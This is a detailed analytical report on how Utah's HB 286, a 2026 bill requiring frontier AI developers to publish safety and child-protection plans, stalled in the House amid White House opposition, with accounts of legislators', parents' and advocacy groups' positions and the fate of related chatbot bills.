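Fiefia told Adam Raine's story again, this time saying that the company had rushed the chatbot out "to beat a competitor two weeks early" and had not followed its own safety protocols, UPR reported. In committee he had also said that competition hurried the release, but had described the competitor's model as already out. The new charge about safety protocols suited the bill better than the committee version had, because HB 286 would have penalized a large developer for breaking its published plans.

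Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader of the House, then moved to circle the bill, and the House set it aside. Neither UPR's report nor the action log gives a reason for the motion. A copy of the log shows zero votes on each side, which is consistent with a voice vote, and no representative had to go on record for or against the bill. Some trackers are misleading on this point. The Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, places HB 286 at the stage "House Floor Vote" on 5 February, but the only action it lists for that stage after the third reading is the circling.

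A circled bill can still pass. The next day, the sponsor of HB 45, a fire code bill, asked the House to circle it, according to the *House Floor Time Report*, floor notes from UASD, an association of Utah's special districts. The House passed HB 45 by 68 votes to 1 on Monday 9 February, according to UASD's *House Floor Time* (2026). HB 286 also had time to return, since the ordinary deadline for House bills was almost four weeks away.

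But HB 45's sponsor asked for that bill to be circled, whereas the majority leader made the motion to circle HB 286. This suggests that House leaders made the decision, or at least supported it. Fiefia may have agreed so that he could negotiate changes or look for votes. He was the only member who could move to uncircle the bill, and the log has no record of the House doing so.

### The circling came before the White House memo

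UPR's report wrongly puts the White House memo "just days earlier" than the circling, which makes Snider's motion look like a response to it. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is dated 12 February, a week after the circling in the legislature's log. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, gives the same date for the memo. The log has no entry for HB 286 between 5 February and 3 March, so a second circling after the memo does not explain UPR's order of events. The title of Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) could easily give readers a similar impression.

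The memo therefore cannot have caused the circling, though earlier private pressure could have. Axios reported that the White House was pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill, and that effort may have begun before the memo. House leaders could also have anticipated the objection on their own, because Trump's order had been public for eight weeks and Cullimore had said in January that HB 286 might conflict with it.

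## February 2026: the White House memo and the response to it

### The conversations, the memo and its publication

The White House pressed Fiefia in private before it put anything in writing. On 15 February Axios reported that White House officials had spoken to him several times over the previous two weeks and urged him not to move HB 286 forward. Axios did not give the dates of those conversations, but some may have taken place before the House circled the bill on 5 February.

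The details come from one unnamed person, who cited conversations with the White House. The person said the officials offered no changes that could have made the bill acceptable, and that one of them said nothing Fiefia did would make him happy. Fiefia has confirmed the contact on the record, but not the refusal to negotiate. In a statement to Axios, he thanked the White House for its "engagement" and said the two sides "did not fully align on the path forward". According to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, he later said the memo was no "huge shocker" because he had already been hearing the administration's concerns.

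The White House memo, dated 12 February, consists of a heading and one sentence, with no signature or addressee. It came from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles the president's relations with state and local governments. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and viewed it as "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

Reports differ on who received the memo. Axios described it as a letter to Cullimore, the Senate majority leader. Deseret News (2026) reported that it went to "top lawmakers", while Mitchell (2026), in *‘Social Media Murdered My Son’*, wrote that it went to the bill's sponsor. All three could be right if the office sent it to several people.

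The White House wrote to Cullimore even though HB 286 was still in the House, where he had no vote. But the bill would also have needed the Senate's approval, and he had already warned that it might conflict with Trump's order. House members who learned of the memo to him had a reason to doubt that the Senate would pass the bill. The choice of recipient may also explain why Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 died in the Senate, which it never reached.

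### What the White House objected to

The office gave no legal reason for opposing the bill, disputed no particular clause and proposed no amendment. Fiefia could not tell from the memo whether lower penalties or a narrower definition of an incident would have satisfied the office, although the word "unfixable" implied that they would not.

Senator McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The bill would have let developers redact sensitive material from what they published, but the state office would still have collected reports of stolen model weights and summaries of risks from internal use. Foreign intelligence services might want such documents, so a security objection was at least possible.

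Michael Toscano, who directs the technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, doubted that national security was the real motive. He told NPR that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had pushed hardest to loosen controls on Nvidia chip exports to China, KUER reported. "So they want it both ways," he said. His argument is relevant to whether Sacks was sincere, but it does not show that the bill posed no security risks.

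A second clue came in April, when the Republican sponsor of a similar bill in Tennessee said he had amended it at the White House's suggestion to cover only chatbots, Axios reported. If officials took the same view in February, they objected to the duties on frontier developers and could have tolerated rules for chatbots. "Unfixable" may have meant that HB 286 would have been a different bill without its frontier duties.

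Trump and his advisers argued for a single national standard at the signing of the December order and afterwards. At the ceremony, Trump said that AI developers needed "a central source of approval" and could not get "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. Sacks said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had already passed over 100, with "50 states running in 50 different directions". Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later told reporters that innovators needed certainty about how they could develop their products and that only Congress could provide it.

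Parts of this argument do not apply to HB 286. The bill required no approvals, and its main duties would not have fallen on start-ups. The concern about a patchwork of state laws is more relevant. A developer that already complied with California's SB 53 would have had to write a child protection plan for Utah and report more kinds of incident. Companies large enough to be covered could have managed the extra work, but other states could have added requirements of their own.

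Model Republic argued that Sacks should have welcomed the bill by his own standards. Sacks had praised Governor Hochul for bringing New York's law closer to California's, and Fiefia had started from California's law. The comparison is imperfect because Hochul was weakening a bill that New York's legislature had already passed, while Fiefia wanted another state to adopt such a law.

HB 286's similarity to California's law may even have counted against it. Axios pointed out that the two measures could together set a national standard in practice, just as Congress was preparing for another fight over preemption. The White House wanted Congress to write a lighter standard, so it had a reason to stop a Republican state from adopting California's, however well Fiefia drafted his version. This would explain why officials offered no amendments, though they did not give this reason.

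### The promise to leave child safety alone

At the signing ceremony, Sacks had said the administration would not fight every state AI law. He said child safety was something "we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that". He later wrote on social media that the order "does not mean the Administration will challenge every State AI law", according to the California broadcaster KION.

Critics of the memo accused the White House of going back on its word. The Institute for Family Studies wrote that the White House appeared to have broken its promise on child safety. An opinion article in Deseret News, based on the institute's polling, said the White House had "reneged" on a compromise with Republican states. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, dismissed the earlier assurances as "lip service" in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *White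 House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*.

On 26 February a White House official denied the charge without discussing the memo, saying that the administration "fully supports child safety" and had "never told a State" that it could not protect children, according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). An official later told NPR much the same, on condition of anonymity, and also did not comment specifically on the memo.

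The executive order gives the critics less support than they claimed. Its exemption for child safety covered only the proposal to Congress, not lawsuits, funding conditions or memos. Casey Mock, a lecturer at Duke University, had made this point in December in *Tomorrow's Mess*, a blog post republished by the National Education Policy Center. *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*, from the child protection group PACT, also noted that the order's threat of litigation had no exception for child safety.

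Mock added that, based on his conversations with governors' offices, Sacks seemed to be misleading Republican governors about how far the exemption went. Mock's account is secondhand, and he opposed the order. But Sacks's public remarks at the ceremony also went further than the order's text, so the accusation of a broken promise has to rest on what Sacks said rather than on the text.

Whether the memo broke that promise depends partly on whether HB 286 was a child safety bill. Some of it was, but much of it, including the public safety plan and the reports of critical safety incidents, was about catastrophic risk. An official could therefore have opposed the bill without objecting to protecting children.

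In that case, officials could have asked Fiefia to remove the rules on catastrophic risk. This would have been practical, because the bill gave each subject its own plan. Instead, the office opposed the whole bill, and Axios's source said no change would have satisfied the White House.

The official's denial is defensible if read literally, because opposing one bill differs from telling a state that it may not protect children. The Utah House also passed a separate chatbot bill by Fiefia, HB 438, later in February, apparently without White House opposition. But the critics had complained about pressure rather than a ban, and Sacks had promised not to push back. The memo at least partly broke that promise, since it opposed new duties to protect children and left Fiefia no way to keep them in the bill.

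### Fiefia and Cox

Fiefia responded mildly at first. He told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue", not as an attempt to shut the bill down. He had good reason to be polite, because HB 286 was still formally pending and he had other technology bills before the legislature. After the session he was blunter, telling NPR that the administration's intervention had kept the bill from reaching a vote. He also said that Congress was too gridlocked to act and that states like Utah should step in.

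Governor Cox spoke about the dispute at a Politico event for governors in Washington, a week after the memo's date. He said that "regulation should be left to the states". "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model," he said, but he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He said he expected the Supreme Court to back him.

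News reports correctly presented these remarks as a rebuke to the White House, but KUER did not quote Cox asking legislators to pass HB 286. The bill also covered both sides of his distinction. The child protection plan dealt with chatbots that children used, where he wanted the state to act, while the public safety plan covered models that companies were still developing or using internally, which he seemed more willing to leave alone.

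By September, Cox had moved closer to supporting the rest of the bill's provisions, but at the federal level. Gehrke (2026) reports in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Cox urged Congress to set a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports.

### Parents, billboards and conservative critics

In late February ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety, sent a letter asking Cox, Cullimore, Speaker Schultz and Senate President Stuart Adams to move HB 286 forward. Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Ogden, led the effort. Her 16-year-old son Mason died by suicide in 2022, and she blames the stream of videos about suicide that TikTok had shown him. Deseret News counted nine parents among the signers and Mitchell counted ten.

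Utah News Dispatch reported that the parents called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had offered no specific objection, legal argument or amendment. They also urged Utah's leaders to "stand up to David Sacks". They mainly argued that social media companies had never had to disclose what they knew about the risks to children, and that AI companies were now trying to avoid the same duty.

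Many of the harms the parents described, including fentanyl sales and sextortion, came from social media, and HB 286 would not have applied to TikTok's video recommendations. Their experience was therefore evidence of what can happen without disclosure, but not evidence that this bill would have prevented the harm. DeSerio also overstated the bill's reach when she told Mitchell that companies would have to reveal "every safety testing result" before a release. The bill required summaries, which companies could redact.

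A White House spokesperson replied that Trump had called for a national framework that "protects children, prevents censorship, respects intellectual property, and safeguards communities". The spokesperson added that the administration was having "productive conversations" with state and local leaders while working with Congress on legislation. Neither point addressed the parents' complaint that nobody had told them what was wrong with HB 286.

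About a dozen child safety organizations also wrote to legislative leaders that week, arguing that nothing in the bill conflicted with Republican priorities. Melissa McKay, who had testified for the bill in January, led them. Her Child First Policy Center spent what she called a "few thousand dollars" on two digital billboard designs, which were to rotate among four sites in downtown Salt Lake City for a week from 26 February. On one, the center told Sacks to "stay away from our AI transparency bills", Axios reported. On the other, it applied the 90 percent figure from the January poll to "Utahns", although the pollsters had surveyed only voters.

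McKay and the parents attributed the White House's opposition to Sacks. This is plausible because he had criticized California's law and Trump's order gave him a role in choosing which state laws to challenge. But the memo came from a different office and does not mention him, and Axios did not name the official who had spoken to Fiefia. Mitchell reported that the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios heads, had taken no official position on the bill.

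National groups also paid for part of the campaign. Encode AI, one of the two groups behind the January poll, sent mass texts that used the poll's results and blamed "an unelected White House bureaucrat", according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. Encode had given $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign on 14 January, five days before he released the bill. The other group, Secure AI Project, hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, to lobby for it. The newspaper traced much of the two groups' funding and staff to Democratic donors and politics.

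These links make the volume of messages to legislators a poor measure of how strongly Utah voters felt, though they don't make the bill itself better or worse. Both groups said they worked with Republicans and Democrats, but the links also gave Republican opponents an easy way to portray a Republican's bill as a project of the left.

That portrayal would have been harder to apply to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that KUER described as a fierce supporter of Trump. Its survey, conducted before the memo, found that 70 percent of Utah voters viewed AI as concerning or a big threat. The pollsters also showed voters a statement by Sacks, without naming him, about helping American companies win by removing red tape. Thirty percent agreed and 29 percent disagreed. The institute presented this as a poor result for Sacks, but about four in ten voters took neither side.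 The institute had warned against preemption before it ran the survey, although it said in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that it tried to word every question neutrally.

The Deseret News opinion article used the polling to reassure Republican legislators. It said party loyalty mattered but argued that "loyalty should go both ways". It also argued that Trump voters in Utah preferred candidates who held AI companies accountable.

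Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, another conservative think tank, made a more practical criticism in the Washington Examiner article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). He shared the White House's dislike of heavy regulation, but thought officials should have proposed clearer definitions or different penalties if the bill had flaws. He also wrote that the bill gave trial lawyers no private right of action. That was true of the safety rules, but the bill would have let employees sue their employers over retaliation.

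### The letter from Republican legislators

On 3 March, Republican state legislators wrote to Trump about the pressure on Utah and other states. News reports put the number of signatories at 50 or "more than 50". The letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) lists 51 names from 22 states, including 13 from Ohio. The group also organized the letter, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026).

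The signers praised Trump's AI policy and offered to help make state rules more consistent. But they objected to officials pressing legislators to abandon bills on "risks at leading AI labs" and bills to protect young people, so they defended both halves of HB 286. They argued on federalist grounds that states should be free to test policies that Congress might later adopt. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) treats the letter as an appeal to the child safety exemption in the December order, but the signers never mention that order or accuse Trump of breaking a promise.

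Only two signers came from Utah, Representative Paul Cutler and Senator Heidi Balderree. In 2025, 62 Utah legislators had supported the letter against the federal moratorium. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the earlier letter came from Utah's legislature and included Democrats, while a national group organized the later one for Republicans during the last week of Utah's session. Even so, nearly all of Utah's Republican legislators, including Fiefia and McKell, did not sign a public protest about their own state's bill.

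The group also delivered the letter late, on the last ordinary day for the Utah House to consider its own bills. The White House did not directly answer questions about the letter, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*.

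## The reasons Utah legislators gave

Few Utah legislators explained publicly why HB 286 should not pass. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, gave his objections in January, about three weeks before the White House memo. House Speaker Mike Schultz spoke in the week after the memo, and Senator Daniel McCay, a Republican, spoke in April, after the session ended.

### Regulating how companies develop AI

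In the first week of the session, Cullimore told Deseret News that Utah had always favored "a super light touch on the technology and the development of AI". He worried that HB 286 would influence how companies built future models, whereas the state had previously dealt only with the effects of existing ones. He did not consider the bill dead, but he said it needed work so that it would not dictate model development. He expected the Senate to support Fiefia's chatbot bill because it was about consumer protection.

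Cullimore had expressed this view about eight months before the memo, when he told KSL in June 2025 that Congress could reasonably attach conditions to "foundational regulation" by the states. Four days after Trump signed the December order, Cabrera (2025) reported in *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* that Cullimore believed the order would not interfere with Utah's plans to govern how AI interacts with consumers.

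But his objection may have broadened by January. KSL described foundational regulations as rules that restrict the kind of technology companies can develop, and HB 286 did not prohibit any kind of model. In January he was concerned about laws influencing development, which they can do without restricting it. Both descriptions are reporters' paraphrases, so the difference may be only in the wording.

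The bill supports part of his concern. Its first substitute would have required a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a public safety plan. The plan would have had to cover decisions a company makes before any customer sees a model. Utah's earlier AI laws did not cover that stage.

But the company would have decided what to promise. Suppose Cairn, the invented developer from the earlier example, writes in its plan that it removes research on dangerous viruses from its training data. Its engineers later find that this makes the next model worse at biology, so they stop. Cairn would break the law unless it changed its plan and published the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The state could therefore penalize Cairn over a decision about training. But Cairn chose to use the filter, could have left it out of the plan, and could stop using it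 as long as it publicly explained why.

The bill could also have influenced development through publicity. *Taking the necessary time on AI policy*, an opinion article in Deseret News (2026), predicted that critics would use published risk reports to attack developers, who might then slow or stop work on useful models to avoid the political risk. This is a more detailed version of Cullimore's argument, and it appeared on 12 February, the date of the memo. The body of the article does not identify its writer, so it does not count as a legislator's statement.

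That effect is plausible, since public pressure was the bill's main means of getting companies to promise more. But the writer's example is of people using a model in ways that harm children, and a developer would not have had to cover such misuse in its child protection plan. HB 286 defined a child safety risk as harmful behavior toward a minor by the developer's own chatbot.

At the January hearing, Fiefia answered that the bill "doesn't touch development, which means it doesn't stifle innovation", according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute later agreed in the Washington Examiner that it did not "micromanage technical design choices". Haskins is right about the technical choices, but Fiefia's conclusion does not follow, because a reporting duty can discourage a company without changing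 how it trains a model.

Cullimore distinguished between bills more by what they regulated than by how strict they were. In February the House passed Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which covered chatbots that simulate relationships. Utah News Dispatch reported that the bill would have required these chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human. It also banned the chatbots from producing content that promoted suicide or sexual behavior when talking to minors. HB 286 contained no such rules about what a chatbot could say. The Senate also unanimously passed Cullimore's own bill on defamation through AI-generated content.

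By that standard, much of the child protection plan in HB 286 should have been acceptable to Cullimore, because it dealt with chatbots that the public used. The public safety plan did not meet it. Deseret News did not report whether he suggested separating the two plans.

### The intent of the executive order

Cullimore also said that HB 286 could "conflict with the intent of the executive order". This objection was as much about politics as about the bill's contents, because Trump's order threatened states with consequences but did not prohibit legislators from passing bills.

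He read the order's intent correctly on the public safety plan, since the order singled out some state disclosure laws for review. It is less clear whether he did so on the child protection plan. The order's text did little to protect state child safety laws, but David Sacks promised at the signing not to push back on child safety. If intent matters more than text, that promise favored keeping the child protection half of the bill.

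In his reply, Fiefia said he shared the goal of American leadership in AI but did not say whether state disclosure rules got in its way. Cullimore did not explain his position further after the memo, and his office did not respond to several requests for comment from Axios.

### National security

Schultz gave reporters a different reason in the week of 16 February. Utah News Dispatch quoted him as saying he could understand some of the administration's concerns about a state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security".

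Taken literally, this is wrong, because HB 286 imposed duties on developers and a state office, not on the federal government. The bill also protected federal interests by excluding lawful federal activity and by providing for national security redactions and equivalent federal reporting rules. The state office could consider national security before passing reports to other agencies, and its yearly report had to omit information that would compromise national security.

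A narrower version of Schultz's objection is stronger. Developers could redact what they published, but the bill gave them no matching right for the incident reports and risk summaries they sent to the state. It provided that the office "may consider" national security when sharing those reports, but did not require it to. The exclusion for federal activity also did not extend to companies that built models for federal agencies. A developer with a defense contract would still have had to cover its frontier models in its plan and publish a summary before releasing them, though it could have redacted what it published.

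Legislators could have fixed most of this with small amendments, such as requiring the office to protect sensitive material or letting developers send some reports to a federal agency instead. In his published remarks, Schultz did not identify a specific clause or propose a change.

Fiefia had addressed the general issue in January, before Schultz raised it, when he told Deseret News that AI innovation was important for national security, "but we can't lose our children at the same time". He was arguing about priorities and did not say what a state office should do with a report of stolen model weights.

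The national security argument seems to have come from the White House. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told reporters on 17 February that the White House had expressed national security concerns, KUER reported. The White House memo does not mention them, so officials probably raised them in conversation. Cullimore did not raise national security in his January interview with Deseret News. Schultz also attributed the concerns to the administration, although he may have come to share them.

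In 2025 Schultz signed the letter against the federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to FOX 13 News. His two positions are compatible if he thought states should protect consumers and leave national security to the federal government. HB 286 involved both, because it covered AI conversations with teenagers and the theft of model weights.

### More time for study

Schultz also said that the House would continue studying HB 286, while it would "for sure" move ahead with the companion chatbot bill.

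The case for more study was reasonable. Fiefia had released a long and technical bill the day before a 45-day session began. At the January hearing, Representative Paul Cutler said that some of its definitions needed clarity, and Representative Leah Hansen said that families were also responsible for children's safety, KSL reported. Both are Republicans, and both voted for the bill in committee. "Severe emotional distress" was an obvious term to clarify, since the bill left it undefined and an opposing witness had criticized it. The Deseret News opinion article likewise said that a sound law would take more than a few weeks.

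However, much of the bill's wording came from a California law that had been public since September, and the House could have amended the bill on the floor to clarify a definition. Legislators could also doubt the drafting without accepting the White House's position, as Cutler showed in March when he was one of only two Utah legislators to sign the letter asking Trump to stop pressing states to abandon AI bills.

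The chatbot bill's progress also suggests that time was not the only problem. Fiefia had not yet published its text when he released HB 286, but the chatbot bill passed the House in about a month. It did have a head start, because he had based it on recommendations from the state's AI policy lab. Schultz could have asked the lab to study HB 286 too, but Utah News Dispatch and UPR reported only his general promise of further study, with no deadline or list of questions.

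### Child safety and Utah's AI business

McCay gave his reasons in an interview with the Associated Press, published on 19 April in *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026). He thought it was good that the bill had died. He pointed out that it went beyond child safety and would also have protected whistleblowers and made companies disclose risks. In his view, the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business".

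McCay's remarks cannot explain what happened to the bill in February, because he sat in the Senate, which never received it. By April he was defending his seat against Fiefia, who beat him in the June primary, Broadband Breakfast reported. The contest gave him a reason to criticize Fiefia's best-known proposal, though he may already have held that opinion.

He was right that HB 286 went beyond child safety. Many of its rules dealt with catastrophic risks that were not specific to children. Fiefia emphasized the Raine case when he promoted the bill, but he also told the committee in January that companies would have to explain how they would "keep the public safe".

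Legislators have reason to examine the rules in a bill that go beyond children, but the broader scope is not itself an argument against those rules. Gehrke reported that Governor Cox later asked Congress for similar rules, which is consistent with McCay's claim about Utah's economy because a national law would not put one state at a disadvantage.

Riccardi's article gives no figures from McCay to support that claim and no example of a company that would have left. The closest thing to supporting evidence is testimony from Andrew Wood of TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill. Wood said the bill could "meaningfully set back Utah's innovation economy", which was also a prediction.

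The bill was unlikely to drive companies out of Utah, because it defined a frontier developer as anyone who had used enough computing power, wherever they were based. It would have given a large developer with no employees in Utah the same duties as one headquartered in Salt Lake City. Utah News Dispatch reported a similar worry among Republican leaders, that regulating development could encourage companies to leave the country for laxer laws. Moving abroad would not have changed a company's status under the bill either, though Utah might have found it harder to collect a penalty.

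HB 286 would have required nothing of most Utah AI companies, because they had not trained a frontier model. Even a start-up that trained one would not have needed safety plans until its revenue reached the bill's threshold.

The bill could still have done some economic harm. Investors might have taken it as a sign that stricter laws would follow, and that prospect might have mattered to a company choosing between Utah and a neighboring state, even if HB 286 did not apply to it. California and New York had already passed similar laws, but by April their experience could not show whether HB 286 would deter companies from Utah. California's law was seven months old, New York's had not taken effect, and companies are less willing to leave either state because their markets are much larger. HB 286 might have had a small deterrent effect, but nothing McCay said showed that Utah would lose its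 AI industry.

McCay also said that society had survived inventions such as fire, cars and the internet, and that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations". But governments regulate cars and fire heavily, which may be part of why society has coped with them.

Fiefia wanted regulation because of his time at Google, where he managed a team that helped companies use an early AI model. He told Riccardi he had concluded that large technology companies were "worried about making money, not doing right for the human race". He now works for a Utah cloud computing and AI company, so he would have had a personal reason not to drive the industry out of the state.

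### Snider, Adams and McKell

House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle HB 286 on 5 February. News reports of the motion do not quote him giving a reason, either that day or later. His reason matters more than any other legislator's because the bill did not move again after his motion.

Senate President Stuart Adams did not give a reason in the main news reports on the bill either. KUER lists archival audio of him in its *State Street* podcast episode about the dispute, but the episode page does not quote him.

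McKell's only reported explanation was his remark about national security, which described the White House's objection. KUER did not report whether he agreed with it. As the Senate sponsor, he had the most obvious reason among senators to ask what the concern was and whether an amendment could address it, but he did not explain the concern when reporters asked.

### Objections to the bill and deference to the White House

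Cullimore's preference for light regulation of AI development was an objection to the bill itself, and it predated both the executive order and the memo. Cutler and Hansen also expressed their reservations in committee before the memo. Cullimore's concern about the order's intent, also raised before the memo, was a form of deference to the White House. Schultz and McKell raised national security only after the memo, and both presented it as the administration's concern.

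Two outside observers thought that deference to Trump mattered. Cowley and Pignanelli (2026), columnists who represent companies with interests in technology bills, wrote on 18 February that HB 286 "had momentum" before Trump asked Utah's leaders to abandon it. Cowley compared the request to being "called to the principal's office" and said it seemed to have caught legislators' attention. She added that they had many other technology bills to work on and that this one was "not mission-critical". Pignanelli expected them to look for a compromise. He thought they had a reason to keep some state framework in place while avoiding completely contradicting Trump, because the executive order was not a statute and might not survive in court.

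The column is useful as a view from people who work with the legislature, but it quotes no legislators. It also doesn't mention that the House had circled the bill a week before the memo, which makes the claim about momentum doubtful.

When Republican activists asked Fiefia in April about defying the administration, he said defending states' rights was especially important when his own party held the White House, because it showed that the commitment was sincere. He also said the administration wanted "zero regulations on AI". That was an exaggeration, since the White House had already released a framework for Congress that would allow some state rules to protect children.

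Utah's senators did not always do what Trump wanted. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that on 4 March, two days before the session ended, Adams said he knew of no senator willing to sponsor a Trump-backed bill by Representative Trevor Lee. Lee acknowledged that The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints would most likely oppose his bill, so senators may have had a strong local reason to resist. To satisfy Trump, they would also have had to sponsor Lee's bill and vote for it, whereas legislators could satisfy the White House on HB 286 by leaving it on the House calendar.

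## March 2026: the end of the session and what stopped the bill

### The bill's last steps

HB 286 stayed circled on the House calendar for almost four weeks. On Tuesday 3 March the House sent it back to the Rules Committee. On Friday 6 March, the last day of the session, the House struck its enacting clause and filed it, according to the bill-tracking website PRIA. The full House never voted on the bill, and the Senate never received it.

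None of these steps was a judgment on HB 286. March 3 was the last day on which the House could ordinarily consider its own members' bills, so leaving the bill on the calendar would have achieved nothing. The House can also still pass a bill that has been returned to the Rules Committee, as it once did with another bill, according to Open States, a database of state legislation.

The joint rules require the last two steps for every bill that has not passed. In 2023, those steps ended a resolution that the House had approved 70 to 1 (LegiScan, *UT HJR015*, 2023). In 2025, they ended a Senate bill that had never got past its first reading (LegiPlex, *Utah Senate Bill SB0094*, 2025). Utah legislators filed a record 1,015 bills in 2026 and passed 541 (McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues, *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long ‘Groundhog Day’*, 2026), so the other 474 failed.

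HB 286 stalled because of the decision to leave it circled. Fiefia needed a majority to uncircle it, and by Monday 2 March he had little chance of getting one. Speaker Schultz told Deseret News that day that the bill would probably not get a floor vote. He said it "went well beyond protecting kids" and raised "troubling" regulatory questions that lawmakers needed more time to work through.

Fiefia could still have forced the House to vote on a motion to uncircle, but he had other bills to protect. On the same Monday, the House passed HB 408, his bill on moving personal data between social media platforms, and a Senate committee approved HB 438, his bill on companion chatbots. Defying House leaders over HB 286 might have lost him their help with both.

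On the morning of 6 March, Axios' *What we're watching on the last day of the legislative session* (2026) still described the bill's fate as uncertain. Passage was formally possible but very unlikely, because supporters needed two-thirds majorities to get the bill back to the House floor, and the Senate then had to pass it before midnight.

After the session, Fiefia said HB 286 was "meant to start an important conversation about AI transparency", according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. He planned to keep working with industry and others before the next session to refine the approach. In the remarks KSL quoted, he did not blame the White House, but he later told NPR that the administration had kept the bill from reaching a vote.

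### Why the Senate rejected the companion chatbot bill

HB 438 is the closest comparison with HB 286. It had the same sponsor and also aimed to protect children, but legislative leaders supported it. A House committee recommended it 8–1 on 12 February, the date of the White House memo, and the House passed it 68–1 eight days later, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The Senate put the bill on hold on 4 March, lifted the hold the next day and then rejected it 15–12.

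The bill fell three votes short of the 15 it needed, with two senators absent. The Senate had six Democrats, so most of the votes against the bill must have come from Republicans, even though the Republican majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, sponsored it in the Senate.

The main dispute was over which chatbots the bill covered. The director of the state's AI office told a Senate committee that a companion chatbot simulates a relationship with the user and is built around engagement instead of tasks. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said its members supported protecting young people but found several provisions "unclear, overly prescriptive and difficult to operationalize", and it asked for more time. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill to restrict AI “companion” chatbots aimed at children* (2026), an AI-generated summary that misspells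 Fiefia's name, so its details need some caution.

Another automated summary, Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), reports that opponents raised a similar problem on the Senate floor, warning that the definition could cover tools used for education and access to mental health care. This fits the explanation Cullimore gave on the last day of the session. He said lawmakers had been unable to resolve some last-minute concerns from the industry, McKellar and colleagues reported.

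Legislators were still rewriting the bill on the day of the vote. Senator John D. Johnson proposed the fourth substitute that afternoon, according to the Utah Legislature's text of that version. The Senate rejected Cullimore's fifth substitute, which is marked 7:35 p.m. in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

Cullimore's version would have required chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to an AI, instead of every hour as in the House version, according to the Better Utah Institute. It would also have let companies avoid liability for violating the rules on minors by using state-approved age checks. These terms did not win over enough senators.

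News reports of the defeat mention no White House position on HB 438. McKellar and colleagues write that progress on chatbot bills stalled after the White House letter, but the letter was only about HB 286, and the reason they report for HB 438's failure is the one Cullimore gave. PBS Utah's *What’s Next for Bills That Didn’t Pass the Legislature* (2026) reports that Governor Cox was frustrated that the chatbot bill had failed and said the White House wanted states to do everything they could to protect children. The known objections from industry are enough to explain a narrow defeat, though White House officials could also have lobbied senators privately.

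### The AI bills that passed

Legislators did pass HB 276, a deepfake bill by Republican Representative Ariel Defay. It covers counterfeit intimate images and standards for recording where digital content came from, according to LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). Defay said in February that the bill would require large platforms to get the consent of the person depicted before generating an intimate image, and to disclose data showing how an image or video had been changed.

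The House passed HB 276 unanimously. The governor signed it on 24 March, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). Utah News Dispatch reported that Defay said she had worked on the bill with the state's AI office and with companies, and that they had discussed protections against frivolous lawsuits. Legislators also passed Cullimore's bill applying defamation law to AI-generated content.

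These bills show that the memo did not deter Utah legislators from AI regulation in general. The House's 68–1 vote for HB 438, eight days after the memo, is even clearer evidence, because that bill directly limited what chatbots could say to minors.

Unlike the other bills, HB 286 had faced public opposition from the White House and covered how companies assessed and managed models before releasing them. Either difference could explain why House leaders advanced HB 438 and left HB 286 on the calendar, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of White House opposition.

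### What caused the circling

The memo came a week after the bill was circled on 5 February, so it could not have caused the circling. Deseret News (2026) reported on 17 February that House leaders had canceled the floor vote because of "unresolved questions". It did not say what the questions were or who had raised them. They could have been about the bill's definitions, its conflict with Trump's executive order, or objections the White House had made privately.

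The White House may have objected privately. Fiefia told the newspaper that he had engaged with the White House on "every stage of the bill", and some of the conversations that Axios reported may have taken place before the circling. But these accounts show only that the White House was in touch with Fiefia, not that officials had contacted Majority Leader Snider, who made the motion, or asked him to stop the vote.

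Cullimore's doubts in January could also explain why the bill stalled, even without a call from Washington, though one of them concerned the executive order and was therefore partly a response to Trump. His objections would have given House leaders a reason not to use floor time on a bill that might fail in the Senate, but there is no report that he asked them to circle it.

### What kept the bill from coming back

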